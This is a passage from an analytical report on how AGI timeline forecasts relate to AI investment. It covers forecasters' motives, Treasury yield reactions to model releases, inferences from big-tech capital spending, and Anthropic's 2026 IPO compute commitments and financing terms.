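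A claim can be honest even when the person making it has a motive to exaggerate. In a 1973 television debate that Galanos quotes, the computer scientist John McCarthy said he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. He had earlier helped collect papers under the safer title "automata studies", and was disappointed to receive papers about automata. The new name was better for raising money and described more accurately what he wanted to do.

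People who defend early AGI forecasts usually point out that many of the forecasters don't work for AI companies. Kokotajlo's group is a nonprofit, and some of the best-known warnings have come from professors. This is a good reply to the claim that early forecasts are only a sales pitch, but it is weaker as evidence that they are right, because outside forecasters get much of their information from the companies. Outside forecasters can also have their own motives. A think tank that says a technology brings great opportunities and dangers is also promoting the services of people who advise on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast AGI by 2027, went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI.

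Motives can also lead people to predict AGI too late. Researchers who had lived through an "AI winter", a collapse in funding after disappointed hopes, had good professional reasons to sound cautious. One of Galanos's interviewees saw a danger of another winter, and another expected a slowdown because self-driving cars were taking longer than promised. They had no company to promote, but investment in AI has since grown enormously. AI Now cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a fair challenge to some company claims, though a researcher could think AGI requires a new idea and still expect someone to have it by 2030.

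Some forecasters have also been willing to lose money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. It is also only indirect evidence about his timeline, because he was protecting his freedom to criticise OpenAI in general.

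### Do warnings sell AI too?

If promises of AGI help to sell AI, warnings about it might too. The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of existential risk make AI look all-powerful when it is really flawed, and encourage the idea of an arms race that the United States has to win. It also claims that they have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. As support, it cites a magazine interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained why he had become afraid of the technology, but the interview is not evidence that his fear helped anyone sell AI.

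The companies' own histories provide better support. OpenAI's founders wrote in their 2015 announcement that human-level AI could do immense damage if people built or used it incorrectly, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns. Fear of AGI therefore helped create two of the companies now trying hardest to build it. A company can also sell protection against the danger it describes. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, Altman's identity and payments venture, which presents itself as infrastructure for a world transformed by AI.

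People who warn about AGI reply that companies rarely promote a product by saying it might kill everyone. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful, presumably because they expected the truth to reduce sales. Many of those who warn about AGI also want governments to slow or stop its development, which people trying to help the industry would be unlikely to request. And some of AI's most enthusiastic investors, such as Marc Andreessen, have campaigned against the warnings and the regulation that might follow.

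These are good replies, but they don't account for companies' differing interests. A large developer might gain from rules that a small one can't afford to follow, and a company that is behind might gain from a pause. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, and launched his own AI company a few months later.

The larger problem with both charges is that critics can make them whatever a company says. They can accuse it of attracting investors if it says AGI is near, boasting about its power if it says AGI is dangerous, and trying to avoid regulation if it says AGI is far away. If every claim is suspect, suspicion doesn't help anyone decide which claim is true.

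AI Now's claim about warnings is mainly about their effects, so it could be right even if everyone who gives them is sincere. Supporting it would require evidence that investment or sales rise after a prominent warning. The experiment on managers is weak evidence against the claim, because managers who watched a video about AI displacing workers became less willing to adopt it. But investors may react differently from managers, and warnings about losing control of AI may have different effects from warnings about job losses.

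### From a forecast to a budget

No published study appears to trace the effect of a specific AGI forecast on a specific budget. Researchers would need drafts of a spending plan from before and after the forecast came out, and a record of when the planners assumed AGI would arrive in each. If the forecasters later changed their date, researchers could check whether the next draft changed too.

Galanos comes closest, with the psychologist's robot and a story about government funding. The British government had a list of seven "great technologies" to support, and added an eighth after the science minister, David Willetts, had a chance conversation on a train. In the funding case we know who was persuaded and which list changed, but neither case involved a forecast of AGI. AI companies and their investors must have similar records of their own decisions in board papers and investment memos,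 but they have little reason to let researchers read them.

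## Bond and share price reactions to news about AI progress

Market prices are public, so they can provide evidence of investors' beliefs about AI even if investors keep their memos private. If news about AI changes what investors expect, it should also change what they will pay for long-lived assets, including some unrelated to AI. Several economists have therefore looked for evidence of these beliefs in the US government bond market.

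A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises. The US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are close to a real interest rate, the return after inflation. Traders measure small changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

### Why the prospect of AGI should affect interest rates

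In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that short AI timelines should make long-term real interest rates high. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in twenty years, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract money. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). "Transformative" AI changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and in the paper they count AI as transformative if it causes either world economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction.

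A standard formula links the real interest rate to what people expect:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × v

Here ρ is time preference, which covers both impatience and the yearly risk of death, and g is expected yearly growth in consumption. The variance v measures how uncertain that growth is. Risk aversion, γ, reflects how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is certain, the interest rate is 2% when growth is 1% and 31% when growth is 30%.

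Nobody is certain of 30% growth, and a chance of it raises long-term interest rates much less than certainty would. Suppose that growth jumps to 30% ten years from now with probability p and otherwise stays at 1%. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would be so rich that the payment from a thirty-year bond would matter little to them, so the bond's value today comes almost entirely from the chance that growth stays at 1%. The thirty-year rate is about 2.4% if p is 10%, and only 4.3% if p is 50%.

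A 50% chance that humanity dies out before the bond pays gives the same 4.3%, because the bond is again worthless in half the cases. A high interest rate therefore couldn't show whether investors were hopeful about AI or afraid of it, which makes interest rates nearly useless as evidence about the second causal claim, that timelines affect safety commitments.

Uncertainty lowers the interest rate because people save more when they might turn out to be poor. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of yearly growth rises from almost nothing to ten percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by two percentage points, enough to cancel the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

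The theory has other exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The economist Philip Trammell has shown, for example, that new goods can keep extra money valuable however rich people become. Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for ageing might save more to afford it. People may also care mainly about how much they have compared with others, in which case growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. As Chow and colleagues note, neither exception applies to extinction, and expecting it would still raise rates.

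They also found that higher real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the following ten to twenty years, though these periods overlap and so provide few independent observations. Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link, partly because they used short-term rates or cruder estimates of expected inflation. None of these countries has come close to growing by 30% a year, so applying the result to AGI extrapolates far beyond the data.

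In 2023, some people took low interest rates as evidence that AGI was far away. Chow and colleagues added that markets might instead be badly underestimating AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) was less cautious, and called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next twenty years. But a one-year rate reflects expectations for only that year. The thirty-year rate, then 1.6%, is more relevant, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what it would have been if nobody had heard of AI. If it would have been 1%, the calculation above implies that investors saw roughly a one in six chance of explosive growth or extinction.

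In March 2026, Halperin discussed the still-open question of why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). One way around this problem is to look at how rates change when AI news arrives.

### Bond yields around thirty model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the laboratories that were most consistently near the top of a public chatbot ranking.

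Andrews and Farboodi separated releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them by using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be publicly known. To qualify, the system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The median moved to an earlier date around 17 releases and to a later date around the other 13.

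Averaged over all the releases, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If good news about AI raises expected growth, yields should have risen after the impressive releases. The declines came mainly around the 17 releases that brought the AGI date forward, while the changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been chance.

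Interest rates respond to inflation figures, central bank meetings and much else, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to estimate how often such a pattern would appear by chance. They replaced the real release dates with random dates, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. The test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random. That assumption fails if one laboratory rushes out a model because another has just released one.

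The time-shift test allows for such races. It keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole history of yields up to 199 trading days backwards or forwards against them. It assumes instead that daily changes in yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out every model released after 7 July 2025.

The table gives p-values from both tests, corrected for the number of different bonds. Each is roughly the probability that at least one bond would change by at least this much if AI releases had no effect.

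| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days either side | Time-shift test, 15 days either side | Time-shift test, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI date moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and much weaker for the longer one. A clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A better test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and check whether yields moved in the same order. Over the shorter window they tended to, with a correlation of about 0.6 for twenty-year Treasury bonds, but over the longer window the correlation fell to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant.

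Andrews and Farboodi tested the decline in longer-term yields in several ways. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse alone could have moved yields. But dropping any single date from the analysis made little difference. Dropping two or three did not change the direction of the result, though some combinations made it statistically insignificant. The decline also remained significant after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

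Share prices showed no such pattern. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, moved consistently around either kind of release. This is only weak evidence against the idea that good news about AGI attracts investment by raising AI companies' share prices, because Nvidia's price swings so much that a modest effect would be hard to see.

It is also unclear which way shares should move, because faster growth raises companies' future profits but can raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. And news that helps one company may hurt another. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares dropped sharply a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the press attributed the drop to R1. The model was a sign of progress in AI, but investors presumably worried that it would reduce demand for expensive chips. A bond's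 payments don't depend on which company wins, so bonds are better than shares for studying beliefs about the whole economy.

### Why would good news about AI lower interest rates?

Andrews and Farboodi start with a simple model in which one average investor stands for the whole economy. If risk aversion is 2 and lower expected growth explains the whole reaction, the average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the cuts add up to about 1.5 percentage points a year. That is a surprisingly large drop given that the models kept improving, although some economists do think widespread use of AI could slow growth.

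Alternatively, each release may have lowered the chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. An impressive model that behaves well might reassure people. The average release would then have cut the yearly chance of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points, for a total of 2.9 points across all releases. A probability can't fall below zero, so unless other news raised it between releases, investors must have initially put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more. It seems very unlikely that bond traders put it that high in the month ChatGPT appeared.

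A lower chance of extreme outcomes also can't be the whole explanation. Such outcomes would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so if they became less likely, both kinds of bond should gain value in the same proportion. Around the releases, however, long-term Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS. Investors may also have started to expect lower inflation.

The other explanations do not treat all investors as one average investor. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI enriches people who own shares and other risky assets, while people who live mainly on wages may see their work lose value. The wage earners therefore want to save, and prefer safe assets such as government bonds. In the baseline version, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*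 (2026). If Maresca is right, the low rates of 2023 were not evidence that AGI was far away.

Ricardo Caballero's explanation also depends on who gains, but it doesn't need anyone to become poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of their money than others. If an AI boom makes them wealthier, they have more to save and put some of it into bonds, which lowers interest rates. Lower rates then help sustain high share prices and further investment in AI. This complicates the earlier suggestion that cheap capital is a rival explanation for AI spending, because in Caballero's model the AI boom is part of why capital is cheap.

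Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a third explanation, in which AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, so the United States would be less likely to have trouble repaying its debt, and investors would accept a lower yield. If this is right, the price of insurance on five-year government debt should have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly didn't, although yields on five-year bonds did fall. So this explanation has less support than the other two, though the insurance covers only outright default, and investors may be more worried about inflation.

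Some professional investors find these ideas plausible. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower interest rates over the medium term even if it eventually raises growth, because people save as a precaution and expect the government's finances to improve. But PIMCO cites Andrews and Farboodi as well as Kung and his co-authors, so its view partly repeats their research.

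A more familiar argument predicts that good news about AI should push interest rates up, because companies that expect AI to be profitable want to borrow and build. Yields fell, but this effect may still exist and be smaller than the others. Good news can even reduce borrowing for a while if companies delay investments that they can't reverse. AI companies don't seem to have done this, since their spending rose steeply over the same period.

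None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise when a release pushed the AGI date back. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 better releases and by 0.5 points even around the other 13. But the forecast was above 95% by late 2023 and had little room to rise after that, so this evidence comes almost entirely from the earliest releases.

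### The opposite result for open models

Nearly all the models in this research were closed, meaning their makers kept the weights secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample contained 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including releases from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

Yields on thirty-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases, much as before, and rose by 11 to 15 around open releases. When Björkegren pooled the two groups, the effect was close to zero. The rise is less certain than the fall, and in some checks Björkegren couldn't distinguish it from the ordinary trend. The difference between the groups was more robust.

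This best fits the explanations based on who gains from AI. A closed model brings most of its profits to one company and its shareholders, while an open one may spread them across many firms and customers. Many firms might also borrow to build systems around an open model, which would raise interest rates. It is harder to see why a closed model would make government debt safer and an open one would make it riskier. However, adding Meta and DeepSeek, which develop open models, didn't change Andrews and Farboodi's results much, so the findings may depend heavily on which models count as major.

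Björkegren also divided the releases by whether the Metaculus date for AGI had moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in yields. In Andrews and Farboodi's paper, a difference between those groups was the main reason to think that investors were responding to the pace of progress towards AGI rather than to something else about new models. The two papers use different models and periods, and Björkegren's attempt to divide the releases by both openness and forecast was too imprecise to resolve the disagreement. Until someone reconciles the two results, the evidence linking yields to AGI dates is considerably weaker than the evidence linking yields to closed releases.

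### Reading expectations from capital spending

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work out what companies would have to believe for their spending to make sense. They use the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, including estimates for 2026 and 2027.

In their model, a company wants an amount of AI equipment in proportion to how productive that equipment is. Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and the companies were only replacing it, they must have owned about $620 billion worth. From 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion. Let M be the factor by which productivity has risen. The companies have to replace what wears out in the first year, expand their stock to M times its old size, and then replace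 a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

620 × (0.25 + (M − 1) + 0.75 × M) = 2,452

This gives an M of about 2.7. Repeating the calculation for each company gives 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle.

The paper forecasts that the American economy will grow by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points in total by 2030. Only the lowest figure follows from the spending so far. The higher ones assume one or two further jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and chose the years partly because industry forecasts cover them. They also cite the Metaculus AGI date in support. The higher figures therefore aren't independent evidence that AGI is near, because they are partly based on forecasts that it is.

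The model also helps explain the puzzle about bonds. In the model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but this growth is so uncertain that the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. An investor could therefore expect a large AI boom and still accept an ordinary yield on a government bond.

Wachter and Wachter's reasoning is circular if it is used to show that expectations caused the spending. They assume that companies invest because they expect to profit, then use the investment to measure how much the companies expect. If Meta had bought its chips only because it feared Google, the formula would still return a large M. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem, warning that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that each company may be investing as if it will win a race that most must lose.

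Even if its assumptions are right, the model explains spending up to 2027 without an AGI forecast. It treats that spending as a response to a jump in productivity that happened before 2024. A company that had more customers than it could serve would spend the same way, whatever it believed about 2030.

### From a bond yield to a data centre

Thirty release dates is a small sample, and sixteen of them fall in 2025. Each window covers 30 trading days on either side of a release, so the average trading day in 2025 belongs to nearly four windows. Andrews and Farboodi can separate the overlapping effects only by assuming that the effects add up and are the same for every release. Other news also arrives in those weeks, and no set of controls can include all of it.

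Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before the releases. Information may have leaked, since outside testers often see a model early. But METR, for example, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did, and leaks would have to start earlier than that to explain when the fall began. Some of the movement may come from rumours, or from another cause that coincides with release dates.

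The release of a new model shows what AI can do today, what its maker can sell and how its competitors are placed, and any of these could move bond yields without changing anyone's expected AGI date. A forecast published in a week with little other news would be a cleaner test of how yields respond to AGI timelines, especially if it moved the expected date by years and came with no new product. Nobody appears to have studied bond yields around the publication of *AI 2027* or METR's findings on Anthropic. A single forecast would be too few to learn much from, but forecasters now revise their dates often enough to supply a modest sample.

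Finally, the people who trade government bonds mostly don't order chips. Their trades could still affect chip buyers by changing borrowing costs when AI news comes out, and Björkegren found that corporate bond yields moved in much the same way as government ones. But the effect on any one decision is small. If the company in the opening example takes out a four-year loan for its whole $10 billion chip order, a ten-basis-point fall in the interest rate saves it $40 million and lowers the minimum chance of success needed to justify the order from 16.7% to 16.5%.

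The combined effect of many releases could be larger. Using Andrews and Farboodi's original estimates, Björkegren calculates that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. A saving of that size would lower the company's threshold to about 14%, which would change its decision if it put the chance at 15%, but not if it put it at 10% or 40%.

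## Compute contracts and AGI clauses in company filings

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus listing the large payments it has promised to make. Anthropic published one in October 2026, so outsiders can now see roughly how much computing capacity it has ordered, for which years and on what terms. A few of OpenAI's contracts have also made payments depend on the arrival of AGI.

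### Ordering capacity before the customers arrive

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much customers will want, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Many of its contracts run for five to ten years and require a minimum payment even if the capacity goes unused. If demand arrives a year later than expected, Anthropic has to pay for a year of capacity it can't sell.

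In a simple example, a unit of capacity costs 1 and earns 2 if customers use it. Demand will be either 100 units or 33. If demand triples every year, 33 could mean that a forecast of 100 will come true a year late. The table shows the company's profit.

| | Demand is 100 | Demand is 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 100 | 100 | −34 |
| Order 33 | 33 | 33 |

If p is the probability of high demand, the large order does better on average when

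100p − 34(1 − p) > 33

so p has to exceed one half. In general, p has to exceed the cost of a unit divided by what it earns. The example's ratio is realistic, since Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. In early 2025 it earned only $0.40, too little to justify any purchase on current sales alone. Anthropic must have expected something better when it kept buying, though that could have been ordinary sales growth rather than AGI.

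A company with limited cash needs a higher p to justify the large order. Suppose it has 20 in cash, and its future business is worth another 100 to its owners. A loss of 34 would bankrupt it and cost the owners 120, so p has to exceed about 70% for the large order to beat the small one. If the company ordered 86 units instead, it would lose 20 if demand was low, which it could just survive. This order beats the small one whenever p is above 50%, and ordering the full 100 is better still only if p is above about 88%. A cautious company can therefore buy most of what it would need under its optimistic forecast without risking bankruptcy.

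Owners who can lose only the cash have the opposite incentive, because their creditors bear the rest of the loss. For these owners, the threshold for placing the large order falls to about 44%.

Competition also lowers the threshold for p. If a rival takes the customers the company can't serve, and the company loses 40 in later profits as a result, p only has to exceed about 39% when cash is plentiful. With both the rival and the risk of bankruptcy, the threshold is about 59%.

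In the example, spare capacity is worthless, but an AI company can use it for research. If the research is worth half of what the capacity cost, the loss from the large order shrinks from 34 to 0.5, and p only has to exceed one third. But the research won't bring in cash to pay the supplier that year, so this helps a company with plenty of cash much more than one that is about to run out.

### Why Amodei bought less than his forecast implied

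Amodei described the same problem in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His hunch, which he put at about 50/50, was that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could get.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027; at fivefold growth, it would reach only $250 billion. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute expecting tenfold growth, even $800 billion in revenue would leave the company bankrupt. He also said a company that bought enormous capacity for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the "geniuses" arrived in mid-2028.

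He was more confident about the technology than about how quickly it would earn money. He thought revenue might follow the capability by a year or two, or conceivably five. If there is a 50% chance that the capability arrives in time, and then a 50% chance that the revenue does too, the probability of high demand is only 25%, below every threshold in the example. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore reasonably refuse to place the largest order.

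Patel objected that Anthropic's purchases would also make sense for someone who thought AI was ten years from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue wouldn't reach the trillions before 2030. He pointed out that the industry was roughly tripling its computing capacity each year, which would bring its yearly cost into the trillions by 2028 or 2029. Patel's objection still matters when inferring a company's timeline from its spending, because someone who expects AGI early but spends cautiously can place the same order as someone who expects it later and spends confidently.

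Two months earlier, Amodei had said that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Under that rule, if the median AGI date moved from 2030 to 2028, Anthropic would change its compute order only if its low-growth scenario also improved. Its compute purchases therefore seem to depend on the pessimistic tail of its revenue forecast, whereas DeepMind's safety plan depended on the early tail of a timeline forecast.

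Amodei's account is some of the most direct evidence that timing affects investment, because he was responsible for the decision and explained it before anyone knew how it would turn out. But he gave the explanation publicly, as a chief executive who needed investors and had reason to present himself as prudent. He also said he had the impression that some competitors hadn't worked through the risks they were taking.

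Buying too little compute also has a cost. In spring 2026, OpenAI suggested that Anthropic had made a strategic mistake by not securing enough, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The main reason Anthropic gave was that it had to use $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The other reason was a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

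### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, came out on 26 October and did not give a total for the company's commitments. Press estimates ranged from at least $518 billion, which Reuters took from an earlier confidential version, to as much as $807 billion in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The second estimate was higher partly because it included spending that Anthropic might never have to make.

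On 2 November Anthropic amended its prospectus to disclose $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls due from 2031 to 2045. METR's findings on Anthropic, published between the two amendments, are unlikely to explain the increase, because contracts of this size usually take more than a few days to negotiate.

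The table lists the largest contracts with stated amounts.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year equipment leases, some starting in 2026 | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
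| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't lease the building in time |

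Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that the payments fall due only as the capacity is delivered. This gives Anthropic some protection if a data centre opens late, but none if customers come later than expected.

The SpaceXAI contract is much easier to leave. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic changed its forecast and gave notice after the initial period, it would owe about three more months of fees, or roughly $9 billion. But SpaceXAI can also give notice, and might do so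 when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most.

About $213.8 billion of the 2 November figure may never come due because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The figure also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Much of this is apparently for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

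Most of these commitments are recent. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude the equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. The AI Futures Project shortened its timeline forecasts during the same six months, but customer demand is enough to explain most of the new commitments. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters, and the company says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve.

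### Could Anthropic pay if AGI came late?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would take in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company expected to raise another $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement. Together, these sums come to about $505 billion, against $452 billion of commitments over the same period. The remaining $53 billion wouldn't cover sales partners' fees and marketing, which together took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, let alone staff.

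If revenue doubled immediately and then stopped growing, Anthropic would have about $230 billion left after those fees and marketing costs. This rough estimate leaves out taxes, interest and any further compute Anthropic might buy, and assumes that it pays for everything on time and in full. It still suggests that Anthropic needs considerable growth, but not AGI, to meet its commitments. A company that expected no AGI before 2045 could have signed the same contracts if it was confident it could double sales of its existing products.

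That growth isn't certain. Customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It warned in the prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

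Growth has already slowed. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, an annual rate of about 4.6-fold. In February, Amodei had given the example of a company that buys compute for tenfold growth and grows only fivefold, which would bankrupt it. His caution looks sensible so far, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic was short of compute and might have grown faster with more. Its revenue also rose about twelvefold over the year to the third quarter.

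Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if the company misses a revenue forecast. A March 2026 deal lets Anthropic cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic used the full amount, the increase would cost it about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute other shareholders.

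Suppliers share the risk too. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the lenders sell the equipment, Broadcom has promised to make up any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that the chips in this deal would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's. A wrong forecast by Anthropic could therefore cause losses for both Broadcom and the lenders.

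### How much a prospectus reveals about belief

The numbers in a prospectus are good evidence of what a company owes, because shareholders can sue over false ones. The descriptions of risk are weaker evidence of what its leaders expect, because lawyers have good reason to include any danger that investors might later complain about, however unlikely. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus is about risks, but the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such documents (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

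Anthropic's list of risks includes unusual items, such as "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that new models will arrive too quickly for it to test properly. In the 2 November amendment, it added that it might soon cross one of its own safety thresholds. CBS News treated the warnings as stark, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger and was trying to sound like a normal company. Both readings are possible because legal warnings list risks without giving their probabilities.

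Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals otherwise. This is closer to a capability forecast than anything in the commitments table. But the risk of losing to rivals is a reason to build self-improving AI even if nobody knows when it will work, so it doesn't show that an expected date determined the size of the orders.

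Investors could infer very little from the absence of a dated AGI forecast in an IPO prospectus. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits if the companies attach suitable warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A chief executive who firmly expects AGI in 2028 and says so on a podcast can therefore still have a good legal reason to leave the forecast out of the prospectus.

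Investors bought the shares despite the 93 pages of warnings. Anthropic priced them at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 the next day (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The sale and the $26 billion private placement together raised $107.3 billion. Some buyers may have been counting on AGI, but Anthropic's sales growth would have attracted buyers anyway.

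### Contracts that turn on AGI

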